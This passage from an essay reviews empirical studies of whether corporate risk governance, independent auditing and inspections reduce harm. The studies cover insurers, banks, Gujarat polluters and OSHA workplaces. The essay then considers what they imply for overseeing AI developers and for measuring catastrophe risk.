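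A similar calculation applies to AI. Suppose six developers agreed to split equally the cost of any theft that caused $1 billion in damage, and one of them had a 0.2% chance of such a theft each year. The expected cost to each of the other five would be only about $330,000 a year. The pool would be more useful if it gave them the right to inspect the risky company and refuse to cover it. US nuclear operators can't run a reactor without insurance, but an AI developer expelled from such a pool could keep operating uninsured unless a law made insurance a condition of releasing a model.

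## What studies show about whether risk governance works

A company may avoid or suffer a disaster by luck, so researchers try to judge whether risk governance works by comparing many companies. In a few experiments, researchers or a regulator randomly chose which companies auditors or inspectors would check. These experiments give much better evidence, but they test auditors and inspectors, not the three lines model as a whole.

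### How researchers tell who has it

Researchers can't directly observe how large numbers of companies manage risk, so they use indirect signs of enterprise risk management (ERM). Many search annual reports and news stories for phrases such as "chief risk officer". Others use a rating agency's grades or ask executives how mature their company's risk management is.

Each method misclassifies some companies. *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations* (2025) points out that a company may practise ERM without disclosing it. Another company may announce a CRO who has no influence. Rating agencies look more closely but grade few companies, and executives who fill in surveys are assessing their own work. Such errors usually make real effects look smaller. If a fifth of the companies in each of two equal groups belong in the other, a true difference of 10% shows up as 6%.

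The more serious problem is that companies choose whether to adopt ERM. The economist David Levine (2012) explained this problem to Congress using a voluntary programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. In his example, 100 companies with average injury rates adopt a safety method that has no effect. Two years later, some have below-average rates by chance, and only those can join the programme. Its members now look safer than other companies and appear to have improved since adopting the method.

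Any company can adopt enterprise risk management, but careful managers with money to spare are probably more likely to appoint a chief risk officer, and their companies might have done well without one.

### Whether ERM makes a company more valuable

Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011), in *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, studied only listed US insurers so that differences between industries would not distort the comparison. They measured value with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Insurers with ERM had a Q about 20% higher than those without it. An earlier version of the paper (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2008) put the difference at 17%.

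The 20% premium for insurers with enterprise risk management (ERM) is suspiciously large. If investors valued an insurer with $10 billion of assets at $11 billion, the premium would raise that to $13.2 billion, and it is hard to believe that a risk officer and a few committees add $2.2 billion. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2010) found that insurers with ERM were larger, had less debt and owned assets that outsiders could value more easily, any of which might affect the share price. They modelled the decision to adopt ERM together with its effect, to separate that effect from the reasons insurers adopt it. This works only if the model accounts for those reasons, and one that could also raise an insurer's value, good management, is difficult to measure.

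*Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2011) measured insurers' risk management with grades from the rating agency Standard & Poor's, rather than by whether they had ERM. Insurers with better traditional risk management, in which each department handles its own risks, were worth more, but those that earned the higher grades for full ERM showed no further gain in value.

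Both results could be right if insurers with ERM also tend to be good at ordinary risk management. The premium Hoyt and Liebenberg found would then mostly reflect that ordinary risk management. In the bakery, cleaning the belt properly would add a lot to the company's value, and discussing the sesame and the supermarket contract at the same meeting would add little more. McShane and colleagues can't rule out a modest benefit from ERM, though, because studies based on ratings tend to have small samples, as Farrell and Gallagher (2015) note in *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity*. Farrell and Gallagher found that companies with more mature ERM were worth more.

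*Market Reactions to ERM Adoption* reports that most studies find that enterprise risk management (ERM) adds value, a few find no effect, and Lin, Wen and Yu (2012) found that it destroys value. One explanation for the poor results is that companies take a long time to learn how to do ERM.

In a 2015 article, Grace, Leverty, Phillips and Shimpi studied which parts of enterprise risk management help companies. Companies performed better if they had a dedicated risk manager and used models of how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Companies whose risk manager had to report to the board or the chief executive also had higher value.

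Even a flawless study of company value would show only part of how risk governance affects the public. If a risk function persuaded its company to buy an expensive safeguard that mainly benefited the public, it would lower the company's value and so look ineffective in these studies.

### Banks in the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis was a better test because it hit almost every bank at once. Researchers could compare how each bank had organised its risk function in 2006 with how the bank fared in the crisis.

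Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They combined six facts about each bank into an index:

- whether it had a CRO
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
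- whether that committee met more often than average

All of the banks had a CRO by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one no longer distinguished strong banks from weak ones, but the CRO's rank still did. In 2009 the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at 44% of the banks. The index therefore largely measures the status of risk staff, which the British parliamentary commission thought was too low.

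Banks with stronger risk functions before the crisis, as measured by Ellul and Yerramilli's index, had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and their shares fell less on their worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the banks from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, the average fall in its shares on their worst days was about 13% smaller the next year, or 4.1% instead of 4.7% for an average bank. Comparisons between banks gave a smaller reduction of about 5%. Strong risk functions also seemed to have kept banks away from risky mortgage securities, but this link disappeared after a fuller adjustment for the banks' size.

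A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its CRO more power, even if the CRO's power doesn't reduce risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did. But the 13% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself, which removes the influence of any lasting culture but not of a change in attitude, such as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the CRO in the same year. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes could not explain the whole effect.

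*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Shares in the 47 banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) on the executive board lost an average of 38.5%, and shares in the others lost 37.9%. After adjusting for other differences, Aebi and colleagues found no significant benefit from either a CRO on the executive board or a separate risk committee.

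The reporting line of the chief risk officer (CRO) seemed to matter. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse. Regulation YY requires the CRO to report to both, a combination the study didn't test separately.

This finding depends on very few banks, because the CRO reported to the board at only seven of the 85 for which Aebi and colleagues had information on reporting lines. Returns varied so much across the full sample that the average for seven banks picked at random would differ from the overall average by more than 13 percentage points about a third of the time. Aebi and colleagues also collected 19 measures of governance, and if none of them mattered, about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The finding is still a modest argument for a direct line to the board, since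 there was a good reason to expect it: a chief executive chasing growth has a motive to overrule the CRO.

Studies disagree on whether directors' expertise helps banks. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance tended to do worse, though the result was often not statistically significant. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, report that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. Directors who understand a complicated trade can use that knowledge to stop it or to ask for a bigger one. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time.

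### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Much stronger evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the most polluting factories there had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, a factory had to change its auditor after three years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, often at a price too low to cover the measurements.

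Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. For two years, these factories had different rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor an average of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories paid.
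3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't its customer, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

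The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by about half as much if the very highest readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

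Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, though reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the engineers who checked their work.

This is the best evidence available on who should choose an auditor, and it counts against the White House accord and Anthropic's draft bill, which both let the developer choose. The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same instrument ten days later, but two competent teams may disagree about how to test whether a model is deceptive, which would make it hard to prove that either had been lenient.

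More frequent inspections alone achieved much less. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes a second Gujarat experiment in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections at 481 of 960 factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that these factories complied only slightly more. The regulator had to choose the extra visits at random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than the visits it targeted itself. The economists estimated that a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Similarly, an internal auditor who samples releases at random would get a fair estimate of the error rate but might miss the worst cases.

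### Workplace inspections and injuries

California's workplace safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar employers. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (plausible range 2% to 18%), and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

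The researchers used insurance claims to count injuries instead of the companies' own logs. Inspectors often make companies keep better logs, so a count based on those logs can make an inspection seem to cause injuries. An AI developer that improves its monitoring would have the same problem, because it would probably report more incidents at first.

The US Department of Labor rated this evidence as moderate. The state had chosen the inspected employers at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from and had to pick the comparison group themselves.

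A larger study avoided that weakness by using a lottery that OSHA ran among 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Inspectors missed some of the selected workplaces and visited some of the others, which makes the effect of inspections look smaller.

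*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that an OSHA inspection reduced serious injuries at the inspected workplace by 9% over five years, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Singleton and Li, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that made an inspection more likely, and found a drop in injuries of about 20%. Both studies found that inspections reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

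### From injuries to catastrophes

| Study | Outcome | Who bears the harm | Distance from an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and Liebenberg; McShane and colleagues | Value of insurers | Shareholders | Very far: value can rise while risk to the public grows |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Share price falls on a bank's worst 5% of days | Shareholders | Far: such days come about 13 times a year |
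| Aebi and colleagues | Bank returns in one crisis | Shareholders | Far: a rare event, but a financial one that hit all the banks together |
| Duflo and colleagues | False reports and pollution | People near the factories | Closer: outsiders suffer, but the harm is easy to measure |
| Levine and colleagues | Injuries and their cost | Workers | Far: injuries are common, and most are limited in scale |

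All of these outcomes happen often enough for researchers to count, but catastrophes don't. Suppose a typical AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and strong risk governance halves this to 0.5%. If researchers followed ten developers with strong governance and ten without it for a decade, there would be a 61% chance of no catastrophes among the ten with strong governance and a 37% chance among the ten without it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be unsurprising in either group, even though developers in one group have twice the annual risk of those in the other.

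If the yearly chances of a catastrophe in the two groups are *p* and *q*, a standard formula puts the sample needed in each group at about 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)² company-years. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With chances of 1% and 0.5%, each group needs about 4,700 company-years. Twenty developers would take more than 460 years to provide enough data for both groups, and the data would include about 70 catastrophes. The California injury study, with 5,593 company-years in total, would have been too small. If the industry as a whole, rather than each developer, caused one catastrophe a century, the study would take more than 9,000 years.

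Real developers would be even harder to study, because they would change their methods after the first catastrophe and a flaw shared by several models could cause disasters at several companies at once.

By the same formula, researchers would need only about 39 audits in each group to detect a fall in false reports from 29% to 6%, as in Gujarat. Six developers with eight major releases each a year would supply enough in less than two years, although the number needed would be higher because releases from the same company resemble each other. Researchers could assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common pool and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

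Such an experiment could show whether evaluators had become more truthful, but not whether a catastrophe had become less likely. Researchers would also need good reasons to think the tests in those reports measure the risk of catastrophe, because a safety measure can improve even as a disaster approaches, as BP's injury rates did before Deepwater Horizon.
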